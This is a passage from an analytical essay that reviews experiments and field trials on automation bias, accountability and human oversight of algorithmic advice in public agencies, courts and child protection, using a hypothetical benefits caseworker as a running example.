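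Accountability may matter most when the software is poor. *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* describes an experiment in which fifty-two undergraduates had to identify targets in a simulated combat task, using an aid that was either 60 or 80 per cent reliable. Students with the less reliable aid made more identification errors, but this difference disappeared among those held accountable.

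A forum can judge an official by the result of a decision or by how he reached it. If Weller is accountable for results, he can be blamed whenever an honest claimant loses her payment, even if nothing in the file could have warned him. If he is accountable for his process, he must show that he read the letter and considered it, whatever the result. Kupfer and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which process accountability improved people's decisions and outcome accountability did not. This makes sense because an official has more control over whether he reads a letter than over whether his decision turns out to be right. The findings also support the Amsterdam court's approach in the Uber case of asking what the reviewers had done.

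There is less evidence on process accountability when people work with AI. In *Accountability Increases Resource Sharing*, forty people managed resources with an AI agent, and half expected to justify their strategy afterward. That half shared more with the agent and took more time. But the experiment measured cooperation and output, so we can infer little from the extra time about whether they would have caught a bad recommendation.

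Kupfer and colleagues tested a notice close to what a European employer or agency might use. Ninety-three people, most of them students, played personnel managers and chose five of ten applicants for each of two jobs. A dashboard rated the applicants, and for each job the researchers had made it overrate two who lacked an essential qualification and underrate a third by failing to recognise an academic title. Participants could find these errors only by opening more detailed pages. One group read that Article 22 of the GDPR obliged them to verify the ratings, that they were responsible for the decision, and that they would have to answer questions about their reasoning.

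The notice made people feel more responsible, by about 0.9 points on a five-point scale. It did not significantly change how much they checked or how well they chose. In the first task, they picked an average of 4.16 suitable applicants out of five, compared with 4.10 in the control group. In the second task, they averaged 4.19, compared with 4.46 in the control group.

Kupfer and colleagues suggest that the notice may have failed because it concerned the outcome rather than the process. This is not fully convincing, because the notice also told people to verify the ratings and to expect questions about their reasoning. They also suggest that the control group may have felt accountable too, since everyone in an experiment expects to be evaluated, and this seems more likely. In addition, each group had only about thirty people, and most participants did well anyway, which left little room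 for improvement. The experiment shows that a legal notice can make people feel responsible without making them check more, and many agencies could easily mistake the feeling of responsibility for more checking.

### Warnings, training and a second person

A third group in the personnel experiment saw no legal notice but was told that similar systems had made errors and that participants should check the relevant information. This changed their behaviour more than the legal notice did. In the first task they opened an average of 15 pages of detailed information, compared with 8 in the control group. In the second task they read more of the applicants' conversations with a chatbot.

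The extra reading had no measurable effect on their choices. They picked 4.39 suitable applicants in both tasks, which was not significantly different from the control group. But they rated their own decisions half a point higher on a five-point scale than the control group did. Across all participants, people who opened more pages chose better applicants. Checking therefore probably helps, but the difference may be partly because more able or more motivated people check more. An agency that surveys its staff after such a warning could find that caseworkers are more confident even though the number of wrong suspensions has not changed.

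Skitka got a larger effect by teaching people about automation bias itself. In this experiment, 144 students did the flight task alone or in pairs, after one of three kinds of training. One group learned that they could check the aid's instructions against the gauges, and followed 64 per cent of the wrong ones. Another learned that they must check, and followed 55 per cent, a difference that could have been due to chance. The third group also learned that they must check, but was taught as well that people tend to rely too much on such aids, what both kinds of error are, and how to avoid them. This group followed 43 per cent. Adding the word "Verify" to every message on the screen made no difference.

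Training that explained the problem removed about a third of commission errors, while simply telling people to check had no reliable effect. The training did not reduce omission errors, perhaps because a wrong message gives a trained person something to doubt, but nothing prompts them to check when there is no message. After such training, Weller might catch the next misread course fee but still overlook the daughter who moved in with Pickard in January.

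Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reported the same experiment in the *International Journal of Aviation Psychology* and concluded that pairs were as likely as people working alone to miss unannounced events and to follow wrong instructions. The partners evidently did not act as independent checks on each other. Participants overall followed 54 per cent of the wrong instructions. If two people each did so independently, and an objection from either was enough to stop the mistake, a pair would follow only about 29 per cent (0.54 × 0.54).

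The result is relevant to the EU's rule that two people must separately verify a biometric match, but it doesn't show that the rule will fail, because the second student shared a screen with the first and had 75 multiplication problems to do. A second official who sees the photographs without knowing what the first decided is better placed to check the match than that student was, but she loses this advantage if the file reaches her already marked "match confirmed".

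Other researchers have let people experience errors instead of just describing them to people. Kupfer and colleagues cite experiments in which people who had met failures during training relied less on the system afterward. They therefore suggest deliberately adding occasional errors to a system and pointing them out to users who miss them. An agency that plants errors to measure how many Weller catches could use the same files to train him.

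### Explanations and the order of work

Software that explains its recommendations ought to help an official who does not check them because he cannot see what to check. Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, note that earlier results were disappointing. They cite an experiment by Bansal and colleagues (2021) in which explanations made people more willing to accept AI advice but no more accurate.

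Daish and colleagues tried a different kind of explanation, one about the software's bias. Forty-eight Americans without special expertise decided whether to grant parole to people described in short profiles. The researchers built the profiles from real criminal records, which they reworked so that race and sex were unrelated to reoffending. Participants decided some cases alone, some with an AI recommendation, and some with a recommendation and a chart of how biased the AI was against a racial group. The researchers simulated both the recommendations and the charts, and each recommendation was as likely to be wrong as right.

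The chart barely affected how often people followed the AI. They agreed with 58.9 per cent of recommendations without it and 56.6 per cent with it, a difference well within chance. Their accuracy was about 60 per cent in all three conditions. Daish and colleagues report that the share of parole refusals that were correct rose from 45 per cent when people worked alone to 63 per cent with the chart. But half of the candidates had reoffended, so 60 per cent accuracy overall is possible only if more than half of the refusals are correct. The 45 per cent figure may therefore result from averaging across people who refused parole only once or twice, or never.

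The main finding was that decisions became fairer. On average, a participant's accuracy differed between Black and white candidates by 27 percentage points when they decided alone, 17 with the AI, and 11 with the AI and the chart.

But participants made eight decisions alone, sixteen with the AI and thirty-two with the chart, and gaps of this kind shrink as the number of decisions grows. Suppose someone is right 60 per cent of the time whatever the candidate's race. If she judges four Black and four white candidates, luck alone will produce an average gap of about 27 points. With eight of each the expected gap is about 19 points, and with sixteen about 14. The gaps in the experiment were close to these or smaller, so the whole decline could have happened without anyone becoming less biased. Daish and colleagues say a simulation before the study found no significant effect from the unequal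 numbers. An experiment with the same number of decisions in each condition would be much more convincing.

Another possible remedy is to change the order of work, so that Weller would read the file and record whether he would pay before seeing the score. Kupfer and colleagues cite an experiment on hiring in which people who assessed the applicants before seeing an automated ranking were more satisfied with their decisions and felt more capable than people who saw the ranking first. This finding doesn't show whether they made fewer errors. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested three ways of making people think before they accept advice, including making them decide first. Taken together, the three methods led people to accept wrong advice less often than explanations alone did. However, people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance the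 most.

Deciding first at least gives Weller a reason to open the file. But it takes time, and if he has only a minute per file, he could enter "pay" every time and change it whenever the software disagrees. The agency could detect this, because it would have a record of what he entered before he saw the recommendation.

### The cost of disagreeing

Some agencies may ask officials to write a justification when they depart from a recommendation but not when they follow it. An experiment on labelling data shows what such a rule might do. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 online workers to check greenhouse-gas emissions figures against tables in company reports. The workers believed an AI had extracted the figures, but the researchers had written them by hand so they could choose the errors. Some workers only had to mark a figure as wrong, while others also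 had to enter the correct one.

Workers who had to enter a correction, which made disagreeing more laborious, marked fewer figures as wrong. They let more errors through, but they also rejected fewer figures that were right. Their accuracy was 68 per cent, against 66 per cent for the other workers, and the difference disappeared once Beck and colleagues adjusted for the workers' characteristics. In this experiment, four of the seven figures that counted toward the results were wrong. At an agency where only a few recommendations in a hundred are wrong, the same rule might reduce total errors while leaving more people in Pickard's position.

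An agency could remove the asymmetry by asking officials for a short reason in every case, including when they agree with the AI. Beck and colleagues suggest having one group judge whether the AI is right and another make the corrections, so that nobody creates work for themselves by finding an error.

Offering half the workers a bonus of 75 pence for finishing among the most accurate tenth did not improve their accuracy. The bonus may have been too small or too hard to win, or the workers may already have been doing their best on a difficult task. Their results on different kinds of error fit the second explanation, since more effort doesn't help a reviewer who misunderstands a rule. They caught 82 per cent of the misspelled numbers and about 77 per cent of the figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31 per cent of the figures that appeared in the table yet did not count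 under the rules. The misread course fee in Pickard's case was an error of this last kind.

The workers' attitudes mattered more than the bonus. A week before the task, 1,230 of them had answered a survey about AI and automation, and the more sceptical ones let fewer errors through and were more accurate. Agencies should be careful about acting on this, because the researchers did not assign the attitudes and something else about sceptical people may explain the difference. Sceptics also rejected more correct figures, which would do more harm with software that is usually right. The experiment had no group that worked without the AI's figures, so it cannot show how many of the missed errors people would have made on their own.

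### What students and online workers cannot show about officials

Officials could do better or worse than the people in these experiments. A caseworker knows the benefit rules and might catch many of the errors that online workers missed because they did not understand the definitions. But she has also seen the software be right thousands of times, and if the attention account is correct, this will make her check less. Researchers cannot reproduce that experience in an hour, but later experiments with civil servants test people who already have it.

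Errors are also far more common in the laboratory. The flight aid failed on 12 events in 100, more than half of the emissions figures that counted were wrong, and the parole recommendations were wrong half the time. Researchers need many errors to measure how often people catch them. An official whose software is wrong twice in a hundred cases may go a day without seeing an error, and none of these experiments measures how closely people are still reading after that long. The miss rates in the experiments may therefore be too low for such an official. They could also be too high, because the participants had no claimant to think about and nothing to lose by accepting the software's output unchecked.

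The experiments on accountability are the hardest to apply to an agency. A student who expects to explain her decisions to a researcher has no reason to think the researcher prefers one kind of mistake, but Weller has more to fear from paying a fraudster than from suspending an honest claimant. Following the software's recommendation also gives him a defense if he is wrong, which some judges seem to value too. Stricter accountability might make him read more carefully, as it did the students, or it might lead him to suspend every claim the software flags.

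## Experiments with civil servants and other professionals

Officials know their work better than students do, and they have often formed views about the people whose cases they decide. Either could change how they treat an algorithm's advice. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), by Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc, describes three experiments in the Netherlands, two with citizens and one with civil servants, that tested for automation bias and for selective adherence to advice that fits existing beliefs.

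### Three teachers and a score

Participants imagined sitting on a school board and deciding which of three teachers should lose their contract. They saw a numerical score and a written evaluation for each teacher. The teacher with the lowest score was not the one with the worst written evaluation. Some participants read that an algorithm had produced the scores, and others read that human experts had. Both groups saw the same scores, so a difference between the groups would come from the stated source.

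In the first study, with 605 citizens, 11.5 per cent followed the algorithm's score and 11.9 per cent followed the experts' score. The second study (904 people) and the third (1,345 civil servants) also found no sign that people deferred more to the algorithm than to the experts.

Someone choosing a teacher at random would have picked the one with the lowest score a third of the time, so most participants must have read the written evaluations and trusted them more than the scores. Although the two percentages in the first study were close, chance could have hidden a true difference of about five points in either direction if the groups were about equal in size. That is a large difference when only 12 per cent followed either adviser. The later studies make a large difference less likely.

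The evaluation was also on the same page as the score. This makes the task more like Skitka's written story about an engine fire, in which students showed no preference for the computer, than her flight task, in which they had to look away from the joystick to find the evidence. Tom Weller did not read the hospital's letter, so he never weighed it against the fraud score. A school board with three teachers and plenty of time may weigh evidence sensibly, but this does not tell us whether a busy caseworker will look for it.

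### Compared with what?

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc define automation bias as deferring more to a machine than to an equivalent human adviser. This definition isolates the deference that is specific to machines. If people trust a panel of experts just as much as an algorithm, their mistake may be a general respect for official-looking numbers, which replacing the software with a panel would not fix.

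But this definition can give a null result even when people defer far too much to both algorithms and human experts. Suppose that 5 per cent of board members would dismiss the wrong teacher if they saw no score, and that 40 per cent would do so if they saw a bad score, whoever produced it. The difference between the algorithm and the experts is zero, so the definition finds no automation bias, even though some teachers would lose their jobs because of the score. Skitka compared people who had an aid with people who had none, and by her method the same board would show an effect of 35 percentage points.

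An agency choosing between software and a panel of experts needs a comparison of the two. To find out whether its caseworkers catch the software's mistakes, it needs to know how many wrong recommendations they accept and how many of those mistakes they would have made without the software.

In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) gave education experts identical student work with a deliberately wrong score, labelled as coming from either a person or an AI, and let them revise it. When the score was too harsh, the experts' revised scores were 22 per cent further from the objective rating under the AI label than under the human label. For example, if they left a score 5 points too low under the human label, they would leave it 6.1 points too low under the AI label. When the score was too lenient, the label made no statistically detectable difference.

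So the school-board result does not hold for every professional or every kind of error. Goulas and colleagues asked for an adjusted mark, which may matter because someone can correct a mark partway but cannot partly dismiss a teacher. The harsh errors are closest to Joan Pickard's case, because a fraud score that is wrong about an honest claimant is also too harsh.

### The same score under another name

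In their second study, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc also varied the name of the teacher with the low score. Participants were more likely to follow the score when the teacher had a Moroccan-Dutch name, in which case the low score matched a negative stereotype about that minority. The effect was similar whether the score came from an algorithm or from human experts.

The name may have made people trust the score more, or it may have made them more willing to dismiss the teacher whatever the score was. These explanations are hard to separate, and the teacher is worse off either way. But the explanation matters for choosing a remedy, because warning people about algorithms would not help much if they treat a human expert's bad opinion the same way.

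Selective adherence can make a fair algorithm produce unfair results. Suppose a fraud score wrongly flags 100 claimants in each of two neighbourhoods. If caseworkers accept 60 of those flags in one neighbourhood and 30 in the other, twice as many honest people lose their benefits in the first, and an audit of the scores alone would not detect the disparity.

The third study repeated the design with civil servants, and this time selective adherence did not appear. The sample was larger than in the second study, so a shortage of participants is probably not the reason. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc ran the study shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which public authorities' reliance on an algorithm had led to discrimination. They suggest as an explanation that the scandal had made officials more aware of discrimination and algorithmic bias.

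This explanation is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the result, and nobody had tested the same civil servants before the scandal. The second and third studies differ in who took part as well as when. Civil servants may always have been less inclined to selective adherence than other citizens, perhaps because their work requires them to justify unequal treatment. They may also have recognised why a survey about algorithms included a Moroccan-Dutch name and given the answer they thought respectable. Claimants should have benefited if the scandal made officials more careful, but not if it only taught officials what to say in a survey. Repeating the experiment years later could show whether the scandal's effect wears off, but not which of these two effects it had.

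Accountability might be a more lasting remedy for selective adherence than a scandal. *Can accountability moderate decision-makers' biased processing of AI algorithmic advice?*, a follow-up study by Busuioc and Alon-Barkat, proposed repeating the experiment with some participants randomly chosen to be accountable before they decided. The researchers expected this to reduce the bias, since people who know they will have to justify themselves tend to criticise their own reasoning first. No results appear to have been published, and in 2024 the two researchers were still recommending that others test the idea.

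Personal accountability in its usual form may not correct this bias, because an official who has to defend one decision can point to the low score, which is a respectable reason. The bias is visible only when somebody compares that decision with how the official treated the same score in another person's file. A forum that sees one complaint at a time is therefore unlikely to detect it.

### Police officers who already had a view

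Professional experience can also produce selective adherence. In *'Just like I thought'*, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023) gave 124 Dutch police officers up to three invented crimes: a burglary, a cash-machine robbery and a stabbing. A mock AI system, modelled on one the Dutch police were developing, predicted the offenders' escape routes and recommended one of two places for the officer to go. Interviews with police had shown which place most officers would choose. After a cash-machine robbery, for example, they expected the offenders to take a fast car to the motorway. The system recommended the expected place to some officers and the other place to others, with or without a short explanation.

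On a seven-point scale, officers trusted the advice about 0.4 points more when it matched professional judgement. Average trust was still close to 5 when the advice did not match, so officers did not generally dismiss the system. Each extra point of trust was associated with roughly 28 per cent higher odds of following the advice, although this link was only just statistically significant.

Selten and colleagues conclude that officers follow advice that confirms what they already thought. But an officer who already planned to go to the motorway will seem to follow a system that recommends going there, even if the advice had no influence on him. The experiment included a group of officers who received no recommendation, and a comparison with them could have shown whether the advice changed decisions. Selten and colleagues left this group out of the analysis because it could not test any of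 their preregistered hypotheses.

If an official must choose between two options and follows the advice only when he agrees with it, he makes the same choice he would have made alone. This is better for accountability than Weller's position, because the official has made the decision himself, rather than rubber-stamping it, and can be questioned about it. But the software has not improved the decision. It may even make a poor decision harder to challenge, because he can cite the advice in his defence when it matches his choice.

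The experiment cannot show whether officers were right to trust the unexpected advice less, because the crimes were invented and had no correct answer against which to judge it. Selten and colleagues point out that officers may correct a faulty system when it contradicts their experience, but if they ignore all advice they disagree with, even a fair system will not correct their prejudices.

The explanations had no significant effect on trust. One explanation given to officers was that the system had recommended the place near the motorway because robbers often flee that way, which most of them already believed. In *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system* (2025), a predictive-policing experiment with retired officers and lay people, explanations that combined text and pictures did increase the retired officers' trust but did not improve their decisions.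 No form of explanation helped people trust the system to the right degree. An agency that judges explanations by whether they increase staff trust could therefore spend money on them without preventing wrong decisions.

### Hiring and lending with a biased adviser

An organisation may know that its software discriminates and rely on staff to correct its recommendations. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether staff would do so. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) first recruited 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany as applicants. The applicants added up numbers for five minutes, and they chose how much to repay of a small loan that had tripled in value. This gave the researchers a measure of how each would actually perform as an employee or a borrower.

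They then trained AI models on these results. A "generic" model used gender and nationality to predict performance, and it strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. A "fair" model left out both. In the summer of 2023, 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in the two countries chose between applicants in 12 pairs. They worked either alone, with the fair AI, or with the generic AI, and they earned more if they chose applicants who performed well. Those with an AI saw how it had graded each characteristic. The researchers told them whether the system took gender and nationality into account, and warned users of the generic system that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

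The warning made no measurable difference to how closely people followed the advice. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Commission's own summary, correctly emphasises that professionals were as likely to follow a discriminatory AI as a fair one. But they followed neither closely, which readers of the summary could miss. Even when the AI graded the first applicant two points higher than the second, professionals chose the first only about 55 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance.

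This weak influence was still enough to change who got the jobs and loans. Professionals who worked alone favoured women and Germans. With the fair AI, the preference for women disappeared, but the preference for Germans remained. With the generic AI, professionals favoured men and discriminated against Italians. A system with little influence over each choice can still change the overall result if it pushes everyone in the same direction.

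Gaudeul and colleagues describe the low rate of agreement as algorithm aversion. Whichever AI they had, most participants would have earned significantly more by always following it. Those with an AI earned no more than those without. However, the models had been trained on the pool of applicants and not tested on a separate set of people, so they may have performed better here than they would with new applicants. The professionals also had no feedback to show them how good the advice was.

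The study also concludes that people followed the generic AI more often when its preferences matched their own. This could happen without selective adherence, since a manager who prefers men will often agree with a system that prefers men even if she never looks at its advice. A better test is whether people's own preferences affected their choices more when they had an AI to cite. Preferences for a gender or nationality influenced choices about equally with the fair AI, the generic AI and no AI, so the professionals' biases seem to have simply added to the software's.

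Rejecting the generic models' discriminatory advice on principle was likely to cost participants money. Gender and nationality helped to predict performance in this pool, and the generic models were right about 91 or 92 per cent of the time, compared with 84.5 per cent for the fair ones. Employers also have a financial reason to accept such advice. In follow-up interviews with 13 participants, people said they represented their company's point of view and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. A caseworker whose agency sets targets for fraud suspensions may well feel the same.

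They also asked for better guidance on when to override a recommendation. The instructions included a warning that the system might lead them to discriminate but no advice on what to do about it, such as whether to ignore the overall grade, subtract the part due to gender, or follow the recommendation unless the two applicants were close. EU Policy Lab recommends clearer guidelines, monitoring of outcomes, and giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases. Such data would help where warnings and explanations can't, because nobody can see a pattern of discrimination in a single pair of applicants.

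### Cadets and the general public

A few organisations train people specifically to work with AI. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Military Academy, with 702 members of the public in nine countries. The members of the public were all 25 or younger and had attended university. Each person had seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own side or the enemy. An AI or a human analyst then offered an opinion, and the person could change their answer. The researchers described some of these advisers as extensively tested and others as still in testing.

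The researchers looked for automation bias in the five easier rounds, in which participants could check the answer against a guide. Cadets changed their answer to follow wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of rounds, compared with 9.0 per cent for the public. These percentages appear to include rounds in which the AI was right. Among only the rounds with wrong advice, the estimates were 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for the public, after adjusting for age, sex, skill and attitudes to AI. On both measures, cadets made the error less than half as often as the public.

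The second main result is that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of rounds, from which Kahn and colleagues infer that whatever protected the cadets from automation bias did not reduce their algorithm aversion. The figure looks doubtful, because many of the people recorded as rejecting correct advice had probably already given the correct answer and had no reason to switch. Kahn and colleagues counted people as following advice only if they switched to it. They write that they considered only advice that contradicted the first answer, but their totals suggest otherwise. With 236 cadets, five easier rounds each, and AI advice in four rounds out of nine, we would expect about 524 rounds with AI advice of any kind, which is close to the 516 they counted.

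The source of the advice again made little difference, as neither group changed its answers significantly more often for an AI than for a human analyst. Neither therefore showed automation bias by Alon-Barkat and Busuioc's definition, although both sometimes followed wrong advice. The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when told the adviser had been extensively tested, whereas the public hardly distinguished between tested and untested advisers. Paying attention to testing is a good habit, but it could not help the cadets here because both kinds of adviser were designed to be wrong equally often.

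Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training with AI may explain the cadets' advantage, but they did not assign anyone to training. The cadets were also much better at the task, getting 77 per cent of the practice rounds right. The public got 52 per cent, barely better than guessing between two answers, and someone who is guessing has good reason to listen to an adviser. The analysis adjusts for practice scores, but five practice rounds measure skill only roughly. The public also took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, by which time young people everywhere had become more familiar with AI's mistakes. An experiment that gave the training to a randomly chosen half of the cadets would largely settle whether training explains the difference.

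### Caseworkers with a good adviser

The advice in most of these experiments was wrong much more often than an agency would tolerate. In one experiment, caseworkers from nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles answered difficult questions of the kind a caseworker might receive, for which experts had verified the answers. Caseworkers without help got 49 per cent right. Others saw suggestions from a chatbot, whose accuracy the researchers set at levels from 53 to 100 per cent.

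With the best chatbots, which were right at least 96 per cent of the time, caseworkers' accuracy rose by 27 points to about 76 per cent. This large improvement would mean many fewer people getting wrong information, but caseworkers still got about a quarter of the questions wrong and would have done better by copying the chatbot every time.

As the earlier calculations on overrides showed, disagreeing with a very accurate adviser is usually a mistake. But the caseworkers could not know that their chatbot was one of the accurate ones, and caution would have helped them with a poor one. An agency can reduce this uncertainty by telling its staff how accurate the advice has been on similar questions.

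### Invented files and real ones

Nearly all of these experiments use vignettes, short descriptions of invented cases, and leave out much of what makes Weller's job difficult. The police officers considered at most three crimes, and the hiring professionals considered 12 pairs of applicants. None of them had to finish thirty files before lunch or had seen the same software be right for two years. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc themselves warn that automation bias may grow as officials get used to AI, which a single survey cannot test.

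The participants' careers also did not depend on their answers. The hiring professionals could lose a little money by choosing badly, but no manager would ask them why they had ignored the system. If many officials share Weller's fear of paying a fraudster, they will follow a real system more often than an imaginary one. On the other hand, a wrong answer to a vignette harms no one, so participants may take less care than they would with a real family.

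Participants also know that researchers will read their answers. This is a particular problem for research on prejudice, since an official who would treat a Moroccan-Dutch teacher differently at work may avoid doing so in a survey. In the hiring study, 51 per cent of the professionals said beforehand that they preferred male applicants and 60 per cent said they preferred Germans, which suggests that people do not always hide their preferences. But these professionals were judging strangers in a game whose stated aim was to make money, and a civil servant who has just lived through a discrimination scandal is likely to be more guarded. Volunteers may also be unusual. Only about 45 per cent of the invited cadets completed the survey, and fewer than a third of the police officers ended up in the analysis.

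These weaknesses affect some findings more than others. The share of citizens who followed a low score against a good evaluation, 12 per cent, depends on how the researchers wrote the evaluations, so it is very weak evidence of how often a real school board would do the same. The effect of changing only the teacher's name is more informative, because experimenters can easily invent two people with the same score and documents but different backgrounds. An agency's records rarely contain such a pair, so it is hard to tell from them whether the background itself made the difference.

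An agency that plants files with known errors in its caseworkers' queue could combine the strengths of both by adding pairs of files that are identical except for the name. Caseworkers would read them with their usual workload, habits and worries, and would not know which files were tests. The main difficulty is that the test needs many files. If caseworkers suspended 12 per cent of claims under one name and 18 per cent under the other, the agency would need about 550 files with each name to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. A large office could handle that many over several months, but Weller alone could not do so without noticing the test. The test could therefore show that an office treats people unequally without showing which caseworkers are responsible.

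## Randomised trials inside courts and agencies

Suppose Joan Pickard's agency tests its software on real claims by tossing a coin for each renewal and showing Tom Weller the fraud score only when the coin lands heads. If he suspends 9 per cent of claims when he sees the score and 6 per cent when he doesn't, the score caused the difference, apart from chance variation. Comparing this year's suspensions with last year's would not isolate the score's effect, because the claims, staff and rules may also have changed.

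The agency can randomise claims or caseworkers. If it randomises claims, the same caseworkers handle both groups, so differences between strict and lenient caseworkers cancel out. But Weller may learn from the scored claims to worry about unusual deposits in the unscored ones too, which would hide part of the score's effect. Randomising caseworkers reduces this problem, but an office with ten caseworkers then has in effect only ten subjects. In either design, if caseworkers are free to ignore the score, the trial measures the effect of offering it. If Weller looks at only half of the scores available to him, a three-point difference overall means a six-point difference in the claims where he looked.

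The agency still won't know the right answer for most claims, but a trial partly makes up for this by following everyone in both groups. If fewer honest families lose their food money in the group with the score, and losses to fraud do not rise, the decisions have improved on average, even though nobody can tell which individual decisions were better.

### Extra meetings for people who needed them least

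The public employment service in the Swiss canton of Fribourg wanted to find people at risk of long unemployment early and give them more help. *Algorithms, Incentives, and Effort Adjustment* (Arni and Körtner, 2026) describes a trial there of software that forecast how long each new job seeker would take to find work. After the first meeting, the caseworker answered questions about the person's motivation, self-confidence and job applications, and recorded their own forecast. In a random half of the cases, the caseworker then saw the software's forecast. The trial covered 3,183 people who registered between October 2013 and February 2014, and 86 caseworkers, each of whom had some cases with the software's forecast and some without it.

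The software's forecasts were very poor. They explained less than 1 per cent of the variance in how long people were unemployed, compared with 3.3 per cent for the caseworkers' guesses. A forecast that was 100 days longer corresponded to only about 4 more days of unemployment on average.

Caseworkers responded to the forecasts anyway, but they gave the extra help to people with short forecasts, when the service had most wanted to help those with long ones. Showing caseworkers a forecast of 90 days or less raised the chance of a second meeting within a month by about 6 percentage points. Showing them a forecast above 180 days made no clear difference. The share of people with short forecasts who found work within three months also rose by about 7 points, although the effect after a year was smaller and not statistically significant. There was no sign in their later earnings that they had taken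 worse jobs.

The extra meetings could be due to chance. Arni and Körtner also looked at sanctions, places on training and employment programmes, and the number of applications caseworkers demanded, and the forecasts had no clear effect on any of these. Comparing short and long forecasts with medium ones on four kinds of behaviour makes eight comparisons. If these were independent, chance would produce a result as strong as the one for meetings about 7 per cent of the time. The same group also returned to work faster, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

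In the cases without a forecast, caseworkers did not favour people whom they themselves expected to find work quickly. This counts against the familiar explanation of cream-skimming, in which officials concentrate on the easiest cases because successes make them look good.

### How a forecast can create blame

Arni and Körtner think the forecast changed what a supervisor could blame caseworkers for. Without a forecast, if a job seeker is still unemployed after eight months, the caseworker can say that the case was difficult, and the supervisor can't easily check. The caseworker loses that excuse if the forecast was 60 days, but can point to a forecast of 300 days as support.

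In their model, *d* is the number of days the caseworker expects a person to stay unemployed without extra help. Effort *e*, between 0 and 1, shortens this to *d*(1 − *e*). The software's forecast is *p*, and the supervisor tolerates unemployment of up to *κp* days. The caseworker chooses the effort that minimises

*αd*(1 − *e*) + (*β*/2)*e*² + *γB*,

where *B* is 1 if the expected duration *d*(1 − *e*) exceeds *κp* and 0 otherwise. The first term is the caseworker's concern about long unemployment, the second is the cost of effort, and the third is blame.

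Without blame, the best effort is *αd*/*β*, which increases with *d*, so the hardest cases get the most help, as the service intended. But avoiding blame requires an effort of at least 1 − *κp*/*d*, which increases as the forecast gets shorter. Suppose the caseworker expects 100 days and the supervisor tolerates no more than the forecast (*κ* = 1). Avoiding blame then requires no effort if the forecast is 120 days, an effort of 0.2 if it is 80 days, and 0.5 if it is 50 days.

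A second version of the model adds luck, so that effort changes only the probability of missing the supervisor's limit. An extra meeting protects the caseworker from blame most when the expected duration is close to the limit. Blame is already likely if the duration is far above the limit and unlikely if it is far below, so a meeting makes little difference in those cases. The model therefore predicts the most extra effort when the software predicts a quick return to work and the caseworker also expects one. In the trial, second meetings increased most in this group, by about 13 points.

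The model fits the results, but Arni and Körtner built it to explain them, and it assumes that supervisors saw the forecasts and used them to judge caseworkers. Supervisors followed their offices' results and discussed them with staff, and the official performance index gave half its weight to getting people back to work quickly. But other explanations are possible. For example, a caseworker who already thought someone employable may have found a second opinion encouraging and decided that another meeting was worthwhile. The service could have tested the model's explanation by hiding a random half of the forecasts from supervisors.

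If the model is right, it weakens the argument that officials decide better when they must answer for results. These caseworkers put more effort into the people who needed it least, to meet a benchmark that predicted almost nothing. Albright argues that a recommendation can protect an official who follows it from blame. A forecast of the outcome, by contrast, can expose an official to blame when a case turns out worse than expected. A supervisor might do better to ask why one person got a second meeting and another did not, which is closer to the process accountability that worked better in the laboratory.

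### A risk score for child-protection teams

When someone reports possible abuse or neglect in one large Colorado county, a team of about five social workers decides whether to send an investigator. The team reads the allegation aloud, looks up the family's history and must decide unanimously. It sends an investigator in about 30 per cent of cases. In *Better Together? A Field Experiment on Human-Algorithm Interaction in Child Protection*, Grimon and Mills (2026) randomly chose the households for which teams could also see a score from 1 to 20. The score predicted how likely the agency was to remove a child from home within two years. The trial ran from November 2020 to March 2022 and covered 4,681 children in 2,832 reports.

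Grimon and Mills followed the children through hospital records from across the state, which the tool's developers had not used. Children whose teams could see the score later had 21 per cent fewer hospital admissions for injuries, or about 0.13 per child instead of 0.17. This estimate is imprecise (*p* = 0.068), and the data are compatible with anything from 43 per cent fewer admissions to 2 per cent more. An index combining six kinds of hospital visit that can indicate maltreatment fell by 0.05 standard deviations (*p* = 0.046). They had named the six kinds in advance, but not the index. All six fell, so the score probably helped, although the size of the benefit is uncertain.

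The teams did not order more investigations when they had the score, nor did they investigate children with high scores more often. They seem to have chosen different families within each range of scores. Investigators found injuries on about 11 per cent of the children they visited after a team had seen the score, compared with 6 per cent otherwise. The children whom teams with the score decided not to investigate also came to somewhat less harm than the uninvestigated children in the control group, though this difference is only weakly significant. Since the agency investigated neither group, the difference suggests that the score helped teams recognise which children were safe.

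The score could improve decisions without high scores leading to more investigations, partly because it left out the current allegation. The teams knew both the allegation and the child's history. A child with no history could have a low score even if the caller described sexual abuse, which state law required the agency to investigate. Another child could have a high score because of old reports, even if the new one described nothing that counted as abuse.

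A high risk of removal also does not mean that another visit will help. The agency had already investigated 30 per cent of the highest-scoring children in the previous year. A team might reasonably visit a lower-scoring child whose circumstances had just changed and leave a high-scoring child to the social worker already involved.

The score may also have saved the teams some work piecing together long records. When they had the score, they mentioned siblings or custody in their notes about 4 percentage points more often, and their use of words about time, such as "new" or "prior", rose by a similar amount. The reduction in harm came almost entirely from complicated cases, such as those in which the team expressed uncertainty in its notes or talked for at least 15 minutes. We would expect these results if the score freed the team to think about the allegation, but the notes are too brief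 to prove that it did.

### Would the score have done better alone?

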